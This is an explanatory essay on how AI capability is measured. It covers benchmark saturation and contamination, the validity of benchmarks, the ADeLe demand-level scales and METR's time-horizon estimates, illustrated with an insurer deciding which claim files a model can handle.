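Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions are hidden from outsiders, and concluded that secrecy alone is not enough to prevent it. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The data don't support the common expectation that private tests last longer, but they don't rule out a fairly large benefit from secrecy.

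There are better reasons to doubt that secrecy would help. Models do improve, and one that has become good at graduate chemistry will do well on chemistry questions it has never seen. Developers can also learn what kind of questions a private test contains and train on similar ones. The index measures only how closely the top models' scores cluster, so if secrecy prevented cheating and five models still scored 97%, the index would be just as high.

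Secrecy does protect the meaning of an individual score. Suppose the insurer publishes 100 of its files and keeps another 100 of the same kind private. If a model gets 96% on the published files and 81% on the private ones, the 15-point gap roughly measures how much it gained from having seen the published files, which the insurer couldn't detect without the private ones.

Even that protection has to be maintained. Epoch AI makes visitors prove they are human before they can read the records of its test runs, so that bots don't copy the questions into training data. For FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, it shows model outputs on only ten public questions. An insurer that tests a commercial model over the internet sends its private files to the provider, so it should check what the contract allows the provider to do with them.

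### Whether tests measure what they name

These problems matter little if the test measured the wrong thing from the start. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well language model benchmarks support the claims people make from them. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword. A small language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522. The reviewers kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

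A reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering the ability the authors wanted to measure, the tasks they chose, the scoring, and what they claimed from the results. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The review leaves out tests that companies released without a conference paper.

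The table sets the eight recommendations beside the counts that bear on them.

| Recommendation | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only that ability | 21.1% required a structured output format, which can itself cause failures |
| Choose representative tasks | 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% used some |
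| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | No count |
| Compare models with statistics | 16.0% did |
| Analyse the errors | No count |
| Justify the test's validity | 53.4% offered evidence |

Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Convenient data can mislead in ways that are hard to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward ones. An insurer would have the same problem if it built its test from training materials for new clerks, which use round sums.

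Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems, and judge it a generally valid test of solving such problems. But people often cite the score as evidence of "logical reasoning", and each problem also takes reading and calculation. To remove the calculation, they suggest having models answer with an expression such as 3 × 12 + 5, which the scoring software would evaluate. They also suggest having someone rate how much of each skill every problem demands, an idea the next section develops. Models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, so contamination has probably raised the published scores too.

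### Rankings can outlast scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt starts from a puzzle. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock a test set away and hardly ever use it, but they put theirs on the internet and competed on them for years. The results should have been worthless, yet the field made enormous progress by following them.

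His explanation is that the models kept their order even though their scores changed. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. A model's accuracy on ImageNet doesn't carry over to other collections, even similar ones, but its rank mostly does. Researchers built a collection called ImageNot from messy web images, matching ImageNet's size but making it as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

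Hardt doesn't think the reassurance from ImageNet automatically extends to language models. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same photographs, but nobody outside the companies that build language models knows what data they were trained on. A worse model may score higher than a better one because its training included more material relevant to the test.

People also now judge models on many tasks at once, and adding a model to a combined ranking can change the order of the others. Suppose a leaderboard sorts models by their average position over five tasks, where lower is better. A beats B on three tasks and loses on two, so A averages 1.4 and B averages 1.6. Now add a weak model C, which comes last on the three tasks that A wins and lands between B and A on the other two. A's average rises to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads even though neither A nor B has changed.

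Hardt's third worry is that models are becoming more capable than the people who grade them. Models are a poor substitute for human judges because they favour their own answers. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

One remedy for unequal preparation is to give every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). Different benchmarks had ranked the models in contradictory ways, even when they tested similar skills, but the rankings largely agreed after the extra training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two sets of mathematics problems, using a method that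 needs no separate training data.

This is good evidence that much of the disagreement came from preparation rather than ability. It is less useful to a buyer. Zhang and colleagues say they compare models' *potential*, but the insurer will mostly use a model as it comes and may not be able to train a commercial one.

A ranking also fails the first condition for a stable criterion, because it only compares models with each other. The best of ten models may still send out too many wrong letters. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, one of Akhtar's co-authors, distinguishes between using a benchmark to guide progress and using it to certify that a system is ready for use. Hardt's argument supports only the use of benchmarks to guide progress. That is enough for a developer choosing between two designs, but the insurer needs evidence that the system is ready for use.

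### Three repairs and what they cost

The most common fix is to replace the questions regularly. This works well against leaked questions, since a model can't have memorised something written last week, but it does little about saturation. If two models both solve nearly everything at a given difficulty, new questions of the same difficulty won't separate them. LiveBench changes its questions regularly to limit contamination, and it still has the highest index in the table above.

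Replacing questions also means paying people to write and check new ones indefinitely, and it makes scores harder to compare over time. If scores rise from 80% in March to 84% in June, the model could be better or the questions could be easier. To separate the two, the evaluator has to link the question sets statistically, as a later section explains. Some projects keep the test hard by having people write new questions to defeat current models, but the difficulty then depends on which models the writers were trying to beat.

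*Expert-written tasks* can be harder from the start, and they had the better record in Akhtar's data, but they only delay saturation. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts, when the test was released in November 2023. The top five models in Akhtar's data scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. In *RIP classic benchmarks*, Epoch AI says GPQA had remarkable staying power but now considers it clearly saturated. Classic benchmarks used short text questions that were easy to grade and on which human experts beat the models. Epoch AI suggests giving up one of those features, for instance by adding images or setting much longer tasks, and warns that such tests take more time and money to make. Long, open-ended work also needs experts to grade it, which raises Hardt's worry about running out of qualified judges.

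The most drastic fix is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI does this in FrontierMath: Open Problems, choosing problems with a reasonable chance of needing a new idea. No answer can leak because none exists, and the problems aren't limited to what humans can already solve. But each problem works as a test only until someone solves it. The percentage a model solves isn't meaningful either, because nobody knows how hard the problems are or, in some cases, whether they have solutions. If every model fails, the evaluator learns almost nothing about which is best. A success shows that a model solved that problem once, but not how often it makes mistakes on ordinary work.

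The insurer can also test a model on the claims that arrive each week. If it runs the model before any clerk has decided them, there are no answers to leak, and the files reflect the current policy wording. The company then has to wait for the clerks' decisions, which may take months for some disputed claims. Most of the files will be routine, so the company still has to rate their difficulty.

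## Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

One way to rate a claim file is by how much of each ability it demands, such as how well someone has to read, how much law they have to know and how clearly they have to write. Exam boards and education researchers have long rated exam questions this way. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, turned the idea into a method for AI called ADeLe, short for *annotated demand levels*. They released the paper as a preprint in March 2025 and published the final version in *Nature* under the same title in April 2026 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

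### From a written scale to an ability score

ADeLe has 18 scales. A *demand level* is a task's rating on one of them.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking and language | Attention, comprehension, expression, abstraction, finding relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, understanding other minds, logic, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences (including law, medicine and business), everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences |
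| Other sources of difficulty | Unfamiliarity, volume |

A written rubric defines each scale from level 0, where the task needs none of the ability, to level 5+, which has no upper limit. Each level comes with three example tasks. In the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. This task might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

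Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, which required 289,944 ratings. Rating by hand would be very expensive, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each rating, GPT-4o received one rubric and one question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. As a check, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences to reach a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement.

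They then gave the questions to 15 language models, from OpenAI's old and small Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1, and drew 18 curves for each model. Each curve shows how the model's success rate falls as one demand rises. Most questions make several demands at once, so a model might fail an easy chemistry question because the logic in it is hard. To limit this, the point for level 2 on the chemistry curve uses only questions on which no other demand exceeds 2. The curve has the form

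P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The model's *ability score* is a. (Strictly, it is the area under the curve, which is almost the same number if the curve starts near 100%.) The 18 scores together make up the model's *ability profile*.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for natural science. It answered 62% of the 3,785 questions behind that score correctly. If the 699 level-5 questions were each repeated hundreds of times, the test would be harder and the model's accuracy would drop below 40%. Its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability score would still be 4.3.

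### Matching a profile to a task

Zhou and colleagues give an example with four unnamed abilities. A system with scores of (1, 2, 4, 2) faces a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0).

| Ability | System | Task | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| D | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The ratings predict failure because the system falls two levels short of what the task demands on ability B. This shortfall also explains the failure and suggests two remedies, which are to use a system that is better at B or a version of the task that needs less of it. Averages would hide the problem, since the system's scores average 2.25 and the task's demands average only 1.25.

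An office can compare its own tasks in the same way. Suppose the insurer has to email a customer who is away until the 14th to arrange an inspection. It also has to write a letter explaining why the policy covers a ruined kitchen floor but not the leaking pipe beneath it. Someone applying the published rubrics might rate the two tasks like this:

| Scale | Email arranging the inspection | Letter explaining the partial refusal |
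|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 2: simple inference from plain statements | 5+: clauses that modify each other through cross-references |
| Expression | 2: short practical message | 3: explanation that anticipates confusion |
| Abstraction | 0: established procedure | 0: established procedure |
| Critical thinking | 1: obvious step | 3: rules applied to a new case |

Reading the policy adds more to the letter's difficulty than the writing does. The writing is only one level harder than the email's, though a manager might expect it to be the hard part. If a lawyer rewrote the exclusions as a plain paragraph and the company put that paragraph into the harness, the comprehension demand might fall to 3, and a cheaper model might be good enough. If the policy didn't cover the situation and the writer had to reason from similar past decisions, the abstraction demand would rise to 2 or 3.

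*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that a company may give a system tasks that require an ability nobody listed and the system doesn't reliably have. For example, writing a letter to a distressed customer also requires judging how the customer will take it, which is a demand on the scale for other minds.

The insurer also needs a margin, because an ability score is the demand level at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, and the insurer wants 97%. With k = 1, a model needs an ability about 3.5 levels above the demand to reach 97%. The refusal letter has an expression demand of 3, so the model would need a score of about 6.5. A steeper curve would need a smaller margin. If the company chose a model with a score of 3, it should expect about half the letters to fail.

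### Familiarity, volume and guessing

Test designers can change how hard a question is without changing the ability it requires. For example, they may use a familiar question, which a model can answer from memory. ADeLe's unfamiliarity scale rates how unlikely it is that a question has appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests.

Designers can also add *volume*. Suppose a test has ten easy sums and gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, though each sum is no harder than it would be on its own. Zhou and colleagues rate volume by the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to complete the task, a measure the next section discusses.

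Guessing makes questions easier, since a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. ADeLe scores how hard a question is to guess on a separate scale from 0 to 100, where a question with four options gets 75 and a good open-ended question gets 100.

Volume is often the easiest of these for an employer to reduce. If a claim lists forty damaged items, the harness can send them to the model one at a time. But if a policy clause only makes sense together with three other clauses, the model needs all four at once.

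Gary Marcus took Claude's sudden failure at the Tower of Hanoi as evidence of the limits of language models. Zhou and colleagues argue instead that extra discs mainly add volume, while the demand for reasoning stays at middling levels. This is probably part of the explanation, but accumulating errors can't account for the whole failure. Seven discs take at least 127 moves and eight take at least 255. If each move carried the same independent risk of error, a model that succeeded 80% of the time with seven discs would still succeed about 64% of the time with eight, but Claude almost never did.

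### What well-known tests demand

The ratings also show whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. A good test of logic should be *sensitive*, with questions at many levels of logical demand, and *specific*, with little demand for other abilities. Many of the 20 benchmarks fell short on sensitivity or specificity. A set of civil service exam questions intended to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale. Several tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty.

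Zhou and colleagues later rated 12 more benchmarks that people cite in arguments over whether language models can reason. GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, is at the low end of the reasoning scales, and most of MATH-500 is at levels 2 and 3. GPQA is hard mainly because it requires scientific knowledge, and its reasoning demands centre on level 3. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, requires more knowledge but slightly less reasoning.

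These differences help explain how researchers reached opposite conclusions about the same models. A small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored near the maximum on GSM8K, but on OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it got 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. The typical reasoning demand rises from about 3 in the easy half to about 4 in the hard half, which is close to the model's own ability, where its success rate falls fastest as demand rises. A reader might conclude from the GSM8K score alone that the model can reason, or from the 13.3% alone that it can't. With the ratings, readers can instead identify the level at which its reasoning starts to fail.

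### How well the ratings predict new results

A profile is more useful if it predicts results on tasks the model hasn't tried. To test whether such predictions are possible, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each model. It uses a question's 18 demand ratings and guessing score to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They tested it on unseen questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks left out of its training, and finally on whole benchmarks left out.

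They report the results as AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table's first three rows come from the *Nature* version and the last two from the preprint. All are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

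| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Best mix of other rating schemes | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.711 |
| A single difficulty rating, 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.840 | 0.788 | large drop |
| Statistical summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | large drop |

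(Two captions in the *Nature* supplement appear to swap new tasks and new benchmarks. The table follows the order in the preprint.)

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict success no better than a language model trained to do so from the question text. On new tasks, they do slightly better. Once the questions have ratings, training the ADeLe predictor takes 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics card for the language model. Its predicted probabilities on new tasks were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the language model. For an insurer that wants to know how many of next week's 300 files will need correcting, accurate probabilities matter more than a small gain in AUROC.

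GPT-4o gave each item a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, the study's closest equivalent to an unfamiliar workplace, this rating scored 0.699, compared with 0.747 for ADeLe's full set of ratings. A company that only wants to send hard files to people could reasonably start with the single rating, but it would need the separate scales to find out why files fail.

Some of the predictive power comes from outside the ability scales. On familiar tasks, a predictor that used only unfamiliarity, volume and guessing reached 0.742.

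Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and isn't the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o's AUROC on new tasks is 0.85 in the preprint.

### Why abilities taken from correlations keep changing

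The more common way to identify abilities is to look at which test-takers do well on which tasks. If people who are good at one spatial puzzle tend to be good at others, those puzzles probably draw on a shared ability. Factor analysis is a systematic way to find a few hidden abilities that account for the differences (the *variance*) in scores. Item response theory, explained in a later section, similarly estimates difficulty from a group's results.

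Inferring abilities from differences in test scores works reasonably well for adult humans because that population changes slowly, but the population of AI models changes every few months. Suppose ten models take tests of reading, arithmetic and law, and all ten read almost perfectly. Their reading scores hardly differ, so the analysis finds no reading ability, even though every question depends on it. If someone then adds five small models that read badly, the analysis does find a reading ability, although the tests and the ten original models haven't changed.

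Zhou and colleagues compare two factor analyses of language models, done a few months apart. One found three factors, which its authors interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The other found a single general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the results most likely differ because the two studies sampled different models.

An ADeLe score depends only on the model's own answers. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes the scales as *criterion-referenced*, meaning a written rubric sets the level of a question regardless of who takes the test. If every new model reads perfectly, reading stays on the list of abilities and those models all score highly on it.

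The scores still depend on which questions are in the battery. A question can be at level 4 for both law and logic, and the rule for drawing the law curve allows this because neither demand exceeds the other. If the battery contained many such questions, a model with weak logic would get a lower score for law. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which demands tend to occur together. Unlike rubrics, correlations can also reveal an ability that nobody thought to write a scale for.

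### Errors in the ratings

GPT-4o's agreement with people was lowest, at 0.75, on the applied sciences scale, which covers law and business and is therefore the knowledge scale the insurer would rely on. For one question about fertilisation, the five people gave a 0 for applied science and GPT-4o gave a 4. According to Zhou and colleagues, whenever the two differed by at least two levels, GPT-4o's rating was higher. If the insurer's ratings erred in the same way, it would send too many files to clerks, which wastes money but is safer than sending too few.

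Ratings from DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different company, agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o's did (0.83) and were nearly as good for prediction. A much smaller Llama model did noticeably worse. When OpenAI retires GPT-4o, a company can therefore switch to another strong model, as long as it keeps a set of files that people have rated and checks the new rater against them.

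The meaning of a level is less clear. Zhou and colleagues say they base the levels on how rare success is among people. A group of 10^l people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who gets a level l task right. At level 2, the group is a hundred people, which implies that about 3% of people can do the task. Yet one of the rubric's examples of level 2 for expression is a brief email to schedule a meeting. In practice, then, a level shows which written examples a task resembles, and a 3 for expression and a 3 for logic may not be equally hard for people.

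### Too few hard questions

Everything above level 4 falls into one open category, 5+. This mattered little for older models, which fail most of those questions. The best models in the study got many of them right, so the point where their success drops to 50% lies beyond the hardest category and has to be estimated by extending the curve. To make the curve fall, Zhou and colleagues assume that success reaches zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half of the total weight in the fit. For a 2026 model that answers nearly every level-5 question correctly, the assumption would largely determine the ability score, so a score of 8 would mean little more than "above 5".

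One proposal is to add questions at levels 6, 7 and beyond as models improve. Old models would fail nearly all of the new questions, so their scores would hardly change. But someone would have to define the new levels, find questions that fit them and re-rate the questions now at level 5+.

The shortage of hard questions also weakens the predictions for the strongest models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but only 0.67 for o1.

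Some scales have few questions at any level. The curves for expression are based on only 290 of the 16,108 questions, with just one at level 5, because most benchmarks ask for short answers that software can mark. An insurer that wants a model to write letters would learn little from the model's expression score.

### Whether one ability can make up for another

The prediction of failure in the four-ability example assumes that strength in C can't make up for weakness in B. Zhou and colleagues also tried simple formulas that allow different amounts of compensation. Each formula uses the curve above, with k = 1, to convert the margin on each scale into a chance of success, and then combines the chances. In the example, the chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The table shows each formula's prediction for the example, ignoring guessing, and its AUROC in the study.

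| How the chances combine | Predicted success in the example | AUROC in the study |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest one decides | 12% | – |
| Geometric mean | 52% | 0.738 |
| A mean between geometric and ordinary | 57% | 0.757 |
| Ordinary average | 67% | 0.741 |

The study's best-performing formula gives the system a slightly better than even chance at a task it is predicted to fail in the example. The AUROC values are too close together to show how much strength in one ability generally makes up for weakness in another, and this probably varies with the task. A model that knows an insurer's standard policy well may get by with less careful reading, but fluent writing won't make up for a wrong total. The main predictor avoids the choice of formula by learning from past results how the demands combine. A company that compares profiles by eye should treat a shortfall on one scale as a reason to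 test the model on that kind of file, not as proof that it will fail.

### Text questions and older models

All the questions are text and come from benchmarks published in 2024. The newest models with published profiles are DeepSeek's small reasoning models, from January 2025. Microsoft reports in its summary that GPT-5 also improves on standard models, but it gives no figures. Neither version of the study tests *agents*, which are models that use tools to work through many steps. Companies now use models this way for longer jobs. The volume scale covers the length of such a job, but no scale covers recovering from a failed database search or remembering what a customer said three days earlier.

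The questions and software are public, so a company could profile a 2026 model itself. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gives similar profiles at about a third of the cost. However, the profile would only measure how the model answers questions, not how well the system of model and harness that the company plans to use would perform.

The scales also leave out what a model tends to do, such as giving way when a customer insists. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring these propensities too. They don't fit a scale on which more is always better, because an insurer, for example, wants a model that doesn't give in too easily or bully customers.

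### Levels defined by human ability

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises governments on economic policy, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine areas of human ability, including language, problem solving, vision and the handling of objects. Each area has five levels, the highest being full human equivalence. The indicators cover robots and images, which ADeLe does not, and a minister can understand them without knowing statistics. But they describe the state of AI in broad terms, so an insurer can't use them to judge which of two claim files is harder. They also can't distinguish between systems that have passed human ability, because the scale stops there.

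### Demand levels as a stable criterion

ADeLe's rubrics describe tasks, so it meets the first condition for a stable criterion, that the definition must not refer to current models. The rater is a model, but the insurer can replace it without changing the definition. ADeLe also meets the condition about fresh tasks better than any fixed test does, because the insurer can rate next week's claims with the rubrics it used last year.

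The method does not yet meet the condition that there be no ceiling. Its scales have no upper limit, but the questions stop at around level 5, which the best models have already reached. This matters less to an employer than to a researcher ranking the best models, because most office work probably falls below level 5 on most scales.

The remaining condition is that the measure should help someone make a decision. A published ability score can't justify sending letters unread, because it marks the level at which a model succeeds 50% of the time and comes from exam questions. The demand ratings are more useful because the insurer can combine them with its own results. It might decide that files rated 4 or higher for comprehension go to a clerk until a system gets at least 97% of a large enough sample of them right. The insurer can then test each new model on those files without changing the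 rule.

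## Rating tasks by how long they take people

Most managers could say that an experienced clerk needs about forty minutes for a claim file, but few could say whether the file demands level 3 or level 4 comprehension. The best-known measure of AI progress, built by the research nonprofit METR, is based on how long tasks take people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

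### From timed people to a curve

For most of 2026, METR's horizons came from 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into classes. Each task has written instructions and a scoring program that checks whether a solution works. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), describes how METR times the tasks. METR times professional engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

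Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times, working alone, and the same program scores the results. The last step, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is to fit a logistic curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds and t is the time the task takes people. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50% and positive when p is higher. The term log₂(t) goes up by 1 whenever the task gets twice as long, so each doubling costs the model β in log-odds. At the 50% point the left side is zero, which gives log₂(t) = α/β, or

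t = 2^(α/β)

Take a model with α = 6 and β = 0.6, and measure t in minutes.

| Success rate | Log-odds | log₂(t) | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 1,024 minutes, about 17 hours |
| 80% | 1.39 | 7.69 | 206 minutes, about 3.4 hours |
| 97% | 3.48 | 4.21 | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5 minutes |

An insurer that needs 97% of its letters to be right should therefore think of this as an 18-minute model, not a 17-hour one.

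Even the 18-minute estimate is unreliable, and the 5-minute estimate is more so. Two numbers, α and β, determine the whole curve, so its top and bottom can't move independently. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns that a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Suppose our model starts to solve some long tasks it used to fail, and the best fit becomes α = 5.2 and β = 0.5. Its 50% horizon rises to about 22.5 hours. But its 80% horizon falls to 3.3 hours and its 99% horizon falls from 5 minutes to a little over 2, although the model has become no worse at short tasks.

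There is also very little data at that end. METR would need hundreds of five-minute tasks to tell 99% from 97% on tasks of that length, and it had 228 tasks of all lengths. A single faulty scoring program could account for the difference. Even the 80% figures may be off by an order of magnitude, according to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026).

### The hours are human hours

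A 17-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a *person* 17 hours. People often misread it as meaning that the model can work by itself for 17 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the calculation ignores how long the AI takes. A model might finish such a task in twenty minutes, or run all weekend and fail, and only the success or failure would affect its horizon. A manager therefore can't use the figure to estimate how long to wait for a result or how long it is safe to leave a model unsupervised.

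A model tends to be able to do a particular task or not, so much of the 50% success rate comes from differences between tasks of the same length. If METR's curve described each task correctly and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have come out all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% did. This is mildly good news for an employer, who may be able to find out which tasks the model can do. However, retrying will fix fewer failures than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance of success.

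### Why the estimates became so uncertain

By early 2026 METR, like ADeLe, had too few tasks that the best models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

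In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, again had a wide interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and works at METR. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the set that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably.

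The interval is lopsided for the same reason. It runs from a bit less than half the estimate to five and a half times the estimate. Opus 4.6 solved plenty of tasks that take people several hours, but there were hardly any unsolved tasks to show the limit of its ability. Most of the long tasks that might have shown that limit also had guessed times, not measured ones.

When there is little data, the analyst's choices start to affect the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR had made a mistake with regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting the mistake cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

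*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measure could not separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out fifteen months later and was plainly better, because their confidence intervals overlap. This slightly overstates the problem, because both models took the same tasks. If METR happened to choose easy ones, both horizons would be too long. Much of the uncertainty is therefore shared and partly cancels when the two models are compared, but it does not cancel when someone wants to know whether a single model can be trusted with an eight-hour job.

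### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a new set of harder tasks that have checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about ten times a year. METR's earlier estimate of seven months means a little over three times a year. The change was gradual. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on Time Horizon 1.1, was describing growth of about ten times a year.

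The new set also includes work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, connects this to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever worked, suits code and mathematics because a computer can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can quickly tell whether the answer was good.

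Kinniment and colleagues do find progress on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. An insurance office has both kinds. A clerk may need the same forty minutes to add up the cost of a kitchen, which is easy to check, as to decide whether a customer's story about a slow leak is believable, which can be checked only after months of dispute, if at all.

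### How far a different analysis changes the answer

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether it goes from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, in a paper from October 2026. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve f that can bend but never go down:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂(t))

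If METR's assumption held everywhere, f would be a straight line. It is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for these models than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

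A more flexible curve always fits the data used to draw it, so they also tested it on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four groups and used it to predict the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The flexible curve was more accurate than the best straight-line version on all twelve of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly GPT-4's generation. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

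The flat stretch therefore changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of current ability. But it could matter a good deal in an office, where much of the work takes between 2 and 30 minutes. If claim files behaved like METR's software tasks, the insurer could sort them by how long they take a clerk and find that its "easy" and "hard" piles were about equally hard for the model. METR's older tasks ended at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no reason in advance to expect a straight line beyond that point either.

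METR treats each human time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or a guess. In the other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (posted on 29 November), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results.

| Change to the human times | Effect on the models' horizons |
|---|---|
| Treat them as uncertain | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
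| Take failed attempts into account | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| Shift them all by as much as one person typically differs from another | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

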